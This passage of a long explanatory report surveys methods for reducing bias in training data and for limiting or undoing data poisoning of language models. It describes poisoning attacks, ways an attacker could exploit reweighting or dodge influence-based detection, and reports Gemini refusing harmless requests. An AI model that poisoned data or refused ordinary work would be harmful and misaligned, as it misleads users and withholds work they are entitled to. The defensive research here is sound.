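| Original sentences | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Swapped copies | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |
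| Both together | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

The original sentences have to stay in the corpus because a model trained only on the copies would learn the opposite stereotype just as strongly. Instead of adding copies, a developer can swap each sentence with probability one half, which gives about 50 of each without making the corpus longer.

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which swaps gendered words, works well for "The nurse said she was tired", but it adds misinformation to the corpus when a developer applies it to history and biography. It turns "She gave birth in March" into "He gave birth in March", and "Swiss women gained the vote in federal elections in 1971" into a false statement about Swiss men. The false statement about voting is more worrying because it reads naturally and contradicts a record of discrimination. Because the swaps follow a fixed list, the errors are also consistent,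 and Krestnikov's small models mostly learned consistent false rules as readily as the truth.

CDA can also weaken a model's general language ability. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) attribute this to swapped sentences that look unlike the text the model learned from. Their method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words, then has a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite each sentence with more context. They generate several rewrites, group those with the same meaning, and measure how uncertain the smaller model is between the groups to find text it would struggle to learn from. They discard the most uncertain 30 percent and fine-tune the smaller model on the rest.

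The table shows their results for GPT-2 and BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. The language score is the percentage of StereoSet items on which a model assigns a higher probability to a sensible continuation than to a meaningless one.

| Measure (ideal score) | BERT, original | BERT, CDA | BERT, Context-CDA | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, CDA | GPT-2, Context-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
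| StereoSet stereotype score (50) | 59.95 | 58.55 | 57.75 | 63.17 | 57.34 | 56.13 |
| StereoSet language score (100) | 79.87 | 68.41 | 78.67 | 77.46 | 69.61 | 75.25 |
| CrowS-Pairs (50) | 58.01 | 54.96 | 53.43 | 51.52 | 50.01 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA recovered most of the language ability that models lost with plain CDA. Its effect on stereotypes was modest. It improved BERT's StereoSet score by only about two points, and plain CDA did slightly better for GPT-2 on CrowS-Pairs. The largest model tested had about a billion parameters, and the method covers only two genders.

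The filter also measures uncertainty rather than truth. A larger model asked to add context to the sentence about Swiss men might write a fluent but false paragraph about their campaign for the vote, and the smaller model might have low uncertainty about it. Parihar and colleagues suggest fact-checking as future work.

Plain CDA does not always improve bias scores. *TriCon-Fair* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compiles earlier results in which CDA lowered GPT-2's StereoSet score for race from 58.9 to 57.3 but raised its score for gender from 62.7 to 64.0. CDA is also hard to apply to dialect. African American English differs from standard English in grammar as well as vocabulary, so swapping word pairs cannot turn one into the other.

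### Giving more weight to the worst-off group

Reweighting changes how much each sentence contributes to the loss without changing its text. If 90 sentences use "she" and 10 use "he", counting each "he" sentence nine times balances the two groups without adding false statements to the corpus. But the model then learns heavily from those 10 sentences, including anything else they contain.

A weight based on group size is only a rule of thumb, since a small group may be easy to learn and a large one hard. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead aims directly at the group on which the model does worst:

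min over θ of [ max over g of E(loss of θ on an example from group g) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, g is a group and E is the expected value, or average. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so it can leave the loss high on a small group if that makes the loss slightly lower on a large one.

In the nurse example, ordinary training settles at a probability of 0.9 for "she". The loss is then 0.11 on sentences with "she" and 2.30 on sentences with "he". Group DRO, the algorithm introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the update, which multiplies each weight by exp(η × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With both weights starting at 0.5 and a step size η of 0.5, one update gives:

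- "she": 0.5 × exp(0.5 × 0.11) = 0.53, which rescales to 0.25
- "he": 0.5 × exp(0.5 × 2.30) = 1.58, which rescales to 0.75

The training program then adjusts the parameters using these weights. A sentence with "she" pushes the model's score for "she" up with a strength of 0.1 (1 minus the 0.9 the model already gives it), and a sentence with "he" pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. The net push is 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.65 downwards. With a step size of 1, the probability of "she" falls from 0.90 to 0.82. Under ordinary training the two pushes cancel exactly, because 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. The worst group's loss is lowest when the probability reaches 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. (The published algorithm draws one group at a time, but the principle is the same.)

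Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) adapted distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to reduce stereotypes in *Robust Debias*. Their method, RobustDebias, uses a small extra network to group sentences by the model's internal representations. It gives rarer topics more weight when grouping, then trains on the highest losses within the groups. They fine-tuned BERT and three similar models on about 157,000 template sentences about gender, race and religion. In a harder test, they added many more sentences about age, ability and body type.

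| Training method | BERT, three topics | RoBERTa, three topics | BERT, six topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.15 | 65.13 | 63.93 |
| Group DRO, grouped by topic | 59.75 | 58.61 | 61.44 |
| Highest losses, no groups | 65.91 | 57.62 | 60.86 |
| Groups found automatically | 53.32 | 55.18 | 57.44 |
| RobustDebias | 52.25 | 54.91 | 56.46 |

These are StereoSet stereotype scores, where 50 is ideal. RobustDebias came closest to 50 in all three columns, and it did not lower BERT's language score compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Group DRO alone did not improve BERT's stereotype scores on three topics.

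The "groups" in this study are topics, such as religion, rather than groups of people. Group DRO prioritizes the topic on which the model predicts words worst, which may not be the topic on which its output is most discriminatory. The models fill in blanks rather than write text, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots.

### Missing labels and hostile groups

DRO requires a group label for each example, and web pages rarely include their author's ethnicity or first dialect. The simplest way around this is to train on whichever examples have the highest loss. But typing errors, gibberish and false statements have high losses too, and in the table this method made BERT's score worse with three topics and better with six. Using automatically found groups gave better scores in all three columns, almost as good as those of RobustDebias. RobustDebias still used the topic of each sentence,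 which Gandhi and colleagues knew because the sentences came from labelled templates.

A developer could train a classifier to guess the labels, but even its confident guesses can be wrong. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an established classifier to find African American English in C4, a public corpus made from Common Crawl, and had three native speakers check samples. The speakers found recognisable features of the dialect in only 23 percent of the texts that the classifier rated more than 90 percent likely to be in it, compared with 45 percent of those it rated 50 to 60 percent likely. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If a developer gave this group extra weight in training, most of that weight would go to such lists.

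An attacker can also exploit the extra weight. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of a million are labelled as a minority dialect, and an attacker planted 500 of them. In ordinary training, the planted documents get 0.05 percent of the total weight. If DRO raises the group's weight to 0.5, they get 25 percent, 500 times as much. Planted text that contradicts the group's honest text would also keep the group's loss high, so DRO could keep raising the group's weight.

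This is a serious weakness because Abbas and colleagues made small models hostile to speakers of African American English with only 200 poisoned examples, none of which were given extra weight. A developer can cap the group weights and limit how much any one website contributes to a group. Small groups can also be checked by hand, since a few people can read 1,000 documents before the developer increases their weight.

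### Unlearning a stereotype

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes a method for models that have already picked up a stereotype. BiasUnlearn works on pairs of sentences that differ in a key word, one stereotyped and one not, and does not need the documents that taught the model the stereotype. It minimizes a sum of three terms:

L = α₁ × L(forget) + α₂ × L(retain) + α₃ × L(KL)

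The forgetting term lowers the probability of the stereotyped sentences relative to the original model. The retention term is the ordinary loss on the counter-stereotyped sentences, so it raises their probability. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the model for changing its predictions on unrelated text. The α values weight the terms. Training changes only a small set of added parameters.

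| Model | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.74 | 50.83 | −0.20 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.26 | 50.62 | −0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.19 | 49.92 | −1.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.69 | 51.71 | −0.40 |

These improvements are much larger than those from Context-CDA, with almost no loss of language ability. However, the training pairs, like the test, came from StereoSet, so the models had trained on very similar examples. The scores on CrowS-Pairs, which was not used in training, are better evidence. Llama 3's score there fell from 74.3 to 52.4 for religion and from 60.3 to 49.6 for gender.

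The forgetting and retention terms both move the bias score in the same direction, and neither stops it at 50. BiasUnlearn therefore mixes some counter-stereotyped sentences into the set to be forgotten. If the score for one type of bias drops below 50, it also swaps the two sets for that type and trains in the other direction. In a test on GPT-2 Large, the full method ended with a bias score of 53.7 after 1,000 steps. Without the mixed-in sentences, the score fell to 44.7, meaning the model now preferred the reverse of the stereotype. Without the Kullback–Leibler term, it fell to 43.1. Removing the retention term damaged the model's language most, cutting its language score from 93 to 58. Liu and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, a common way of training on preferred and rejected answers, but the bias score kept falling the longer they trained.

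The safeguard only watches averages. A model could prefer the stereotype for nurses and its reverse for engineers and still score 50 on gender.

Liu and colleagues then took the parameters they had trained on the pretrained Llama 3 and added them to its chat version, without further training. The chat version's score fell from 66.0 to 50.8. They conclude that stereotypes become fixed in pretraining and persist through later fine-tuning, which fits the finding of Hofmann and colleagues that human feedback barely changed prejudice against a dialect. Their claim that ordinary fine-tuning cannot alter these stereotypes is too strong, since human feedback did greatly reduce open racism. Liu and colleagues did not test whether BiasUnlearn changes how a model judges dialect speakers or job applicants.

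### Filters that remove people

Some discriminatory patterns come from how developers clean the data. C4 exists in versions with and without a block list, which deletes any page containing a listed word. Deas and colleagues estimated that the list removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those that a classifier labelled as African American English. The 37 percent is rough because the classifier makes mistakes. The researchers also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English.

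The block list partly worked, since the native speakers thought a larger share of the text reinforced stereotypes when it was not used. Even with the list, they put that share at about a quarter, though they agreed poorly on which texts these were. They also judged that about half of the texts containing features of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers. Some of these came from companies imitating the dialect in advertising. Giving the remaining documents more weight would therefore teach a model a caricature of the dialect. New text from speakers who agree to contribute it would probably help more.

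Different filters disadvantage different people. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to sentences from Common Crawl that named real people. A list of sexual terms removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. Quality filters removed far more text, and they removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. One based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages popular on Reddit, removed 33 percent of the mentions of Western women and 45 percent of those of Western men. Women made up about 21.5 percent of all mentions before filtering. On these figures, the word list lowers that share to 21.2 percent and the quality filter raises it to 24.7 percent.

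*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) later audited sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list of sexual terms had flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. It had flagged 61 percent of those mentioning women and 47 percent of those mentioning men. These rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show how much of all writing about transgender people filtering removes. A list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

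Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters had flagged. That figure probably overstates the filters' error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences specifically because the automated systems disagreed on them. The students wanted to remove some advertisements for sex workers because the text treated women as goods, and to keep others because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

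### Restoring what an image filter removed

Developers also filter the captioned pictures used to train image generators. In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described how the company had removed violent and sexual images from its image generator's training data. When prompted with "a ceo", a test model trained on the unfiltered data produced more men than women, while one trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 percent, but that of "man" by only 6 percent.

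OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the filters may have been biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives similar reasons for the next version.

The company corrected the imbalance by reweighting. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and multiplied each remaining image's loss by

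weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

OpenAI illustrated the problem with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs, so dogs make up a third of what is left. Given equal samples from both datasets, a classifier should estimate a 0.6 probability that a dog came from the unfiltered one, because 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. Each dog is then given a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives each cat a weight of 0.75, so a dog counts twice as much as a cat, which restores the even balance. OpenAI used a deliberately weak classifier because a strong one might learn to reproduce the filter.

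With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" came within about 1 percent of their original values, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. But the unfiltered model had also drawn mostly male chief executives, so reweighting undid the harm from the filter without correcting the original imbalance. It also can't restore anything that a filter removes completely, because there are no images left to weight.

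OpenAI addressed the remaining imbalance outside the training data. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a system-level technique for prompts that mention a person but no race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

### When the correction ignores context

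In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. The chatbot had produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), and had apparently refused to draw white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people for prompts such as football players. The tuning did not account for prompts where a range is plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning had changed the model itself or the software around it, so the case is not clear evidence against any particular training method.

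This is still the error CDA makes with the sentence about Swiss women. In both cases, a correction that suits a generic nurse or football player also changes statements about particular people in the past. Törnberg's hiring test with Black and white names suggested that language models can overcorrect too.

### Accuracy, fairness and neutrality

Different tasks require different probabilities. If 90 percent of nurses in a country are women, a model asked for that share should answer 90 percent. But it should give the same score to two nursing job applications that differ only in "he" and "she". Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) pushes the probability of "she" towards 0.5 everywhere, which makes the model less accurate about the workforce and doesn't guarantee equal scores for the applicants.

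Liu and colleagues define a debiased model as one that gives any neutral word the same probability regardless of which group the context mentions. This rule makes sense for "competent", but it would also require the model to treat "pregnant" as equally likely for men and women. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing training examples that target a specific harm, such as pairs of applications with equal scores from different groups, and leaving statistical and historical material unchanged. Fine-tuning suits this approach better than editing a pretraining corpus because developers can specify the task in each example.

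Open-ended requests are harder, since a picture of "a CEO" has no correct gender. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported for Fortune that critics of Google's images, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". According to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, some accused Google of having a culture with a "pro-diversity bias", while others saw an honest but flawed attempt to show variety.

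The case against adjusting such images is that a user who requests a picture of a chief executive hasn't asked for the developer's opinion about who should run companies. Users usually can't see the adjustment, it reaches millions of people, and the developer has no public mandate to make it. Following the data at least gives outsiders a rule they can check.

Defenders of adjustment reply that the data already reflects human decisions, including whom photographers chose to photograph and which pictures a filter deleted. DALL-E 2's filter led the model to show chief executives as almost entirely male, although nobody at OpenAI had chosen that result. On this view, leaving the output alone is also a decision about how to show people, for which the developer is responsible.

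Much of the disagreement is about what the output should match. Suppose women appear in 30 percent of the training pictures of chief executives, hold 10 percent of the actual jobs and make up half the adult population. Any of these figures could arguably be called neutral, and developers can train a model to match any of them. OpenAI reweighted its filtered data to match the original, unfiltered data, which is fairly easy to defend because the company was only correcting a distortion it had introduced. Matching the workforce or the population requires a further argument about what the pictures are for, and the right target may differ between a news illustration and a children's book about jobs.

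## Limiting and undoing the influence of suspect examples

Some planted text will get past any filter, and a developer may learn about it only after training. The developer can prepare for this by training the model so that a few documents cannot change it much. Removing their effect from the finished model has proved harder.

### Splitting the data and voting

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided a training set into separate parts and trained one model on each. They then used the models' most common answer as the output. Each example goes to only one model, so adding an example can change only one model's answer.

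Suppose 100 models answer the question of how many people police charged over the Australian bushfires, and 70 vote for 24 and 30 for 183. One more poisoned document can move at most one vote, making it 69 to 31. Nineteen can at worst make it 51 to 49, so the true answer still wins. A twentieth could produce a tie. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the outcome is safe against at least this many added or removed documents:

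(a − b − 1) / 2, rounded down

Altering a document counts as two changes, because it removes one document and adds another, which may go to a different model. The 70–30 vote is therefore safe against only nine altered documents.

A hash function, a fixed calculation on a document's content, determines which model receives the document. An attacker cannot use one document to change which model receives another. Exact copies of a post all go to the same model, but rewording them spreads them across models.

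The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned documents contain, but it protects the winning answer even if that answer is false. In a data void with 250 differently worded false documents and five true ones, about 92 of the 100 models would receive at least one false document, and at most five would receive a true one. The false answer would probably win easily, and the guarantee would then prevent a handful of corrections from changing the result.

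Voting does not help with patterns that run through the whole corpus either. If eight of ten nurses in the training text are women, each of the 100 models will give "she" a probability of about 0.8. When each model votes for its most likely word, "she" wins every time, so voting strengthens the pattern.

The main drawback is that each model trains on very little data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for image classifiers. The last column shows how many training images could be added or removed with correct answers still guaranteed on half the test images.

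| Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs of objects | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs of objects | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs of objects | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

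Using more models allows a wider winning margin, but only if each model still learns enough to vote correctly. Digits are easy to recognise from a few examples, but with the photographs, splitting the data into more parts reduced both accuracy and protection.

Language is much closer to the harder case. Dividing 11 trillion tokens among 100 models gives each 110 billion. At the ratio in the estimate that NIST cites, that is enough to efficiently train a model with about 5 billion parameters, instead of one with 520 billion. Training all 100 would take about a hundredth of the computing power needed for the large model, since each is a hundredth of the size and trains on a hundredth of the text. The obstacle is that 100 small models can do far less than one large one. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents in their experiments. Tolerating that many would require at least 501 models,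 even if they all agreed, and each would have about a billion parameters.

Levine and Feizi avoided most of this loss when an attacker could change only the labels on images. They trained every model on all the images and split only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89.0 percent accurate on photographs and tolerated 392 changed labels. This method doesn't carry over to pretraining text, because the text itself may be poisoned. A developer can start with one pretrained model and split only the fine-tuning data, but then every model that votes inherits any poison from pretraining.

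### Voting on open-ended text

A hundred models asked to describe the bushfires would write a hundred different paragraphs, and none would have a majority. The models can instead vote on one token at a time, and the winning token is added to the text before they predict the next. The closest vote limits the whole answer's guarantee against poisoning, because changing one token can alter everything after it. If a single token in a long answer wins by 51 to 49, the whole answer has no guarantee against even one poisoned document.

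*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested token-by-token voting with 20 versions of Olmo-1B. The attacks poisoned 10 percent of the preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use in fine-tuning, and aimed to inject particular subjects into the model's output.

| Subject | One model, less random output | Vote, less random output | One model, more random output | Vote, more random output |
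|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.1% | 0% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% | 37.1% | 3.0% |

These are the attacks' success rates, which voting reduced to almost zero. The guarantee can't explain this, because with a tenth of the data poisoned, practically every model would have received some poison. The explanation may be that each model trained on only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, since Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success in fine-tuning depends mostly on how many there are. The experiment did not test false factual claims. The system also has to run 20 models to produce each token.

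### Confining suspect data to removable parameters

A training example's gradient gives the direction and strength of the adjustment to each parameter. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked or weakened parts of the gradient for chosen examples, so that those examples mainly changed a designated group of parameters, which they then deleted.

Filtering out the same examples would be simpler, but it does nothing about unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories mentioning trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did.

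Their explanation, which they call absorption, is that the removable parameters learn features from the labelled examples that also help to predict similar unlabelled examples. The rest of the network then has less error to correct on those unlabelled examples, so it learns less from them. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal state, and that position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

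Routing also damaged what the model was supposed to keep, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. In a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology. Deleting the removable parameters raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, more than the 1.69 on virology text. Brief further training repaired most of this damage. After the researchers also tried to restore the virology knowledge with two examples, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text and 0.18 above it on virology text.

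Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking that does less damage. It handles documents in three ways:

- Documents labelled as suspect adjust only the removable parameters.
- The model trains on trusted documents with the removable parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled documents adjust all the parameters normally.

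To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which means that less than 1 percent of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the remaining parameters. With a filter, all 144 million tokens would have had their full effect. The leakage stayed at 2 percent or less with up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

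They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The table converts each method's loss into computing power. A figure of 38 percent means an ordinary model could match the result with 38 percent less computing, and a negative figure means it would need more. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, while the broad filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

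| Test articles | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the broad filter did, but it lowered general performance by about 5 percent. Filtering improved general performance because the models used the saved computing to train on other articles. When the researchers trained the models on biology again, the masked model needed 92 million tokens to relearn what it had lost, the same as after broad filtering. After a standard unlearning method, applied once training was finished, relearning took only 13 million tokens.

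Wrongly labelling a clean document as suspect does more harm than leaving a suspect one unlabelled, because the clean document then trains only the parameters that the developer will delete, and most of what the model learned from it is lost. A developer can reduce this harm by leaving doubtful documents unlabelled and relying on absorption.

Absorption may work much less well for planted misinformation. Spanish and biology have their own vocabularies, while a false report about arson arrests uses the same words as a true one. The removable parameters might absorb true reports as well, or the rest of the network might learn the false number. Neither paper tested false claims, and the largest model in either had 700 million parameters.

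For disputed material, the method has an advantage over filtering because one training run can produce two models, as Shilov and colleagues note, one with the removable parameters and one without. A developer could use the complete model to recognise rumours and the reduced one to answer questions, or delay deletion until fact-checkers have investigated. However, the complete model may learn the routed material poorly. With full masking, the complete model learned biology so inefficiently that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85 percent less computing.

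### Estimating what one example did

If nobody labelled the poison before training, the developer has to work backwards from the model's behaviour. An influence function estimates how much one training example changed the loss on a test example:

influence = −(gradient of test loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of training example's loss)

The gradient of the test loss shows which parameter changes would raise that loss. The other gradient shows how the training example's loss responds to parameter changes. H, the Hessian, measures how steeply the average training loss curves around the trained model. Its inverse converts the training example's gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move, if that example had more weight, before the gradients of the other examples balanced it. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters against the gradient. A positive result means that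 giving the training example more weight would raise the test loss.

In the earlier example with eight true documents and two false ones, the model has effectively one parameter, its score for the false answer. At the minimum, q is 0.2. Raising the score slightly increases the loss on a test with the true answer at a rate of 0.2. It changes a false document's loss at a rate of −0.8 and a true document's at a rate of 0.2. H is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The influences are therefore:

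- False document: −0.2 × (1/0.16) × (−0.8) = 1
- True document: −0.2 × (1/0.16) × 0.2 = −0.25

Deleting one of the ten documents changes the test loss by about −1/10 times that document's influence, so deleting a false one should lower the loss by 0.10. Retraining on the other nine actually lowers it from 0.223 to 0.118, a drop of 0.105.

Each false document has four times the influence of a true one here because false documents are in the minority. The ranking reverses in a data void. With 250 false documents and five true ones, the same calculation gives each false document an influence of 1 and each true document −50. A developer who investigates the largest influences first, ignoring the sign, would start with the true documents. Keeping the sign avoids this mistake, but only if the developer already knows the correct answer to use in the test.

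A large model's Hessian has far too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out and compares gradients from only the last four blocks of a model. This let the team process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At the same speed, 100 million documents would take about 850 chip-hours.

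Examples that weaken a model's safety training often look harmless. To find them, researchers in one study compared the gradients of training examples with those of unsafe answers. They removed the 20 percent that matched best, then fine-tuned models on the rest. This reduced the success rate of one kind of attack on the models' safeguards by up to 22 percent, a better result than they got by having a language model judge the text. Gradients can therefore reveal a connection to unsafe answers that isn't clear from the wording. But the method needs samples of the unwanted output, and a developer who has a sample of a planted claim can usually search for the claim directly.

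### Finding and unlearning poisoned summaries

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, combined influence functions with unlearning. They replaced some training summaries with poisoned ones, using attacks that needed no trigger, and then fine-tuned nine models to summarise news, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. They used GPT-5-mini to distort facts by changing one name, date, number or similar fact in a summary, and to introduce demographic bias by changing details such as a person's gender, occupation or apparent competence. Other attacks reversed a summary's sentiment or added toxic language.

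Their method first estimates each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents. It ranks the examples by the size of that influence, ignoring the sign, and keeps the top 20 percent as candidates.

Automatic checks then test the candidates for signs of poisoning. The factual check measures how well the source document supports the summary. The bias check counts negative descriptions near mentions of each demographic group and subtracts the lowest count from the highest. It is unclear how this would catch a summary that only changes a female manager into a man, since that adds no negative description. The other checks cover sentiment and toxicity, and failing any check flags an example.

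Finally, gradient ascent reverses the usual direction of training on the flagged examples:

new parameters = old parameters + α × (sum of the gradients of their losses)

Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to make an example more likely, so adding the gradient makes the example less likely. The method takes at most 50 steps, with a small step size α. Every ten steps, it tests the model on clean documents and returns to the previous saved version if summary quality has fallen below 95 percent of its original level.

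The table gives percentage ranges across the nine models. The detection figures are for training sets with 10 percent poison, and the recovery figures are averages over poison rates from 5 to 20 percent. Recovery is meant to measure how much of the poisoned behaviour disappeared, judged on new documents.

| Poisoning | Poison found in the top 20% | Precision | Recall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
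| Factual distortion | 74–81 | 88–92 | 86–90 | 82–85 |
| Demographic bias | 71–78 | 86–90 | 84–88 | 82–84 |
| Reversed sentiment | 80–86 | 90–95 | 88–93 | 84–86 |
| Toxic language | 76–83 | 91–96 | 89–94 | 86–88 |

Factual distortion and bias were only slightly harder to find and undo than the cruder attacks, and ordinary summary quality barely changed. Poisoning had also made the models copy more sentences from the source, and unlearning reversed most of that increase.

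The recall figures presumably refer to the candidates alone, because the checks cannot find 90 percent of the poison if only 81 percent of it is among the candidates. Multiplying the two columns for each model gives an overall recall of about 64 to 73 percent for factual distortion and 60 to 69 percent for bias. The recovery figures may be too high, because the same kind of tools selected the examples and evaluated the repaired model.

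Summaries are also unusually easy to fact-check because each one comes with its source, whereas misinformation planted in pretraining data has no accompanying document to check it against. The check would also pass a summary that faithfully repeats a false article.

Thota and Nilizadeh report testing poison rates of 2.5 to 50 percent, far above realistic rates in pretraining. Even the 0.1 percent that Zhang and colleagues used was high for pretraining. At 10 percent poison, the best factual result implies that the method wrongly flagged about 0.7 percent of the clean examples. At 0.1 percent poison, a set of 10,000 examples would contain ten poisoned ones. If the error rates stayed the same, the method would flag seven of them along with about 70 clean examples, so gradient ascent would mostly unlearn good data.

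### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows about the ranking can choose poisoned examples with less influence. Thota and Nilizadeh tested this by dividing the poisoned examples equally among high, medium and low influence. Recall fell from 90.4 to 73.8 percent, and precision fell from 89.2 to 84.6 percent. Combining all four kinds of poisoning in one dataset had a smaller effect, leaving recall at 85.9 percent.

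Recovery under these attacks is 89 to 91 percent in the detailed results but 78 to 82 percent in the introduction, so it is uncertain how much an informed attacker reduces recovery. Each low-influence example may also do less damage, which would force the attacker to plant more of them.

Discriminatory patterns that nobody planted may be even harder to trace. If a pattern comes from millions of documents that each have a little influence, no small group of them stands out. The bias unlearning method of Liu and colleagues avoids this problem because it works without the documents responsible for the bias.

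### Unlearning when every poisoned example is known

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested unlearning on a much easier task in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) and found that it still often failed. They gave eight methods the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10 percent of the computing used in the original training, then compared the results with a model retrained without the poison. They used an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews, usually with 1.5 percent of the data poisoned.

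No method matched retraining across the different attacks. Further training on clean data worked fairly well against poison meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy. In one test, it raised the poisoned model's accuracy from 69.6 percent to 86.7 percent, compared with 89.2 percent after retraining. But it usually failed against attacks on particular answers. Gradient ascent, the method Thota and Nilizadeh used, reduced the image classifier to random guessing in the overall-accuracy test. It helped against other attacks on that classifier but had no similar success with GPT-2.

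The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Thota and Nilizadeh counted an example as recovered if the unwanted behaviour no longer appeared, while Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for any remaining difference from a retrained model. The attack on GPT-2's answers also used a trigger, unlike the summarisation attacks. Still, the results with GPT-2 make it risky to assume that gradient ascent will work on a new task.

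Pawelczyk and colleagues also showed that unlearning can appear to work when it has failed. They added faint random noise to some training examples and found that the model's gradients still reflected that noise after unlearning. Most of the unlearning methods had appeared to work on a standard test, which uses the loss to infer whether an example was in the training data.

Experiments with simpler models support two explanations for why the effects of poisoned examples are hard to undo. Poisoned examples may move a model further than ordinary examples do, so a small computing budget is not enough to reverse the change. They may also move it in directions that clean examples hardly affect. In that case, further training on clean data does little to reverse the change, and an effective method has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

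Adding clean data does not always undo poisoning, which may help explain why ordinary instruction tuning removes some poison but leaves other poison in place.

Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on a similar image classifier, again with all the poisoned examples known. Most of the methods removed a trigger while keeping accuracy high, but they were inconsistent when the poison consisted of wrong labels. Planted misinformation is more like wrong labels than like a trigger, since both misinformation and wrong labels teach a false answer to an ordinary question.

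### When some of the poison is still unknown

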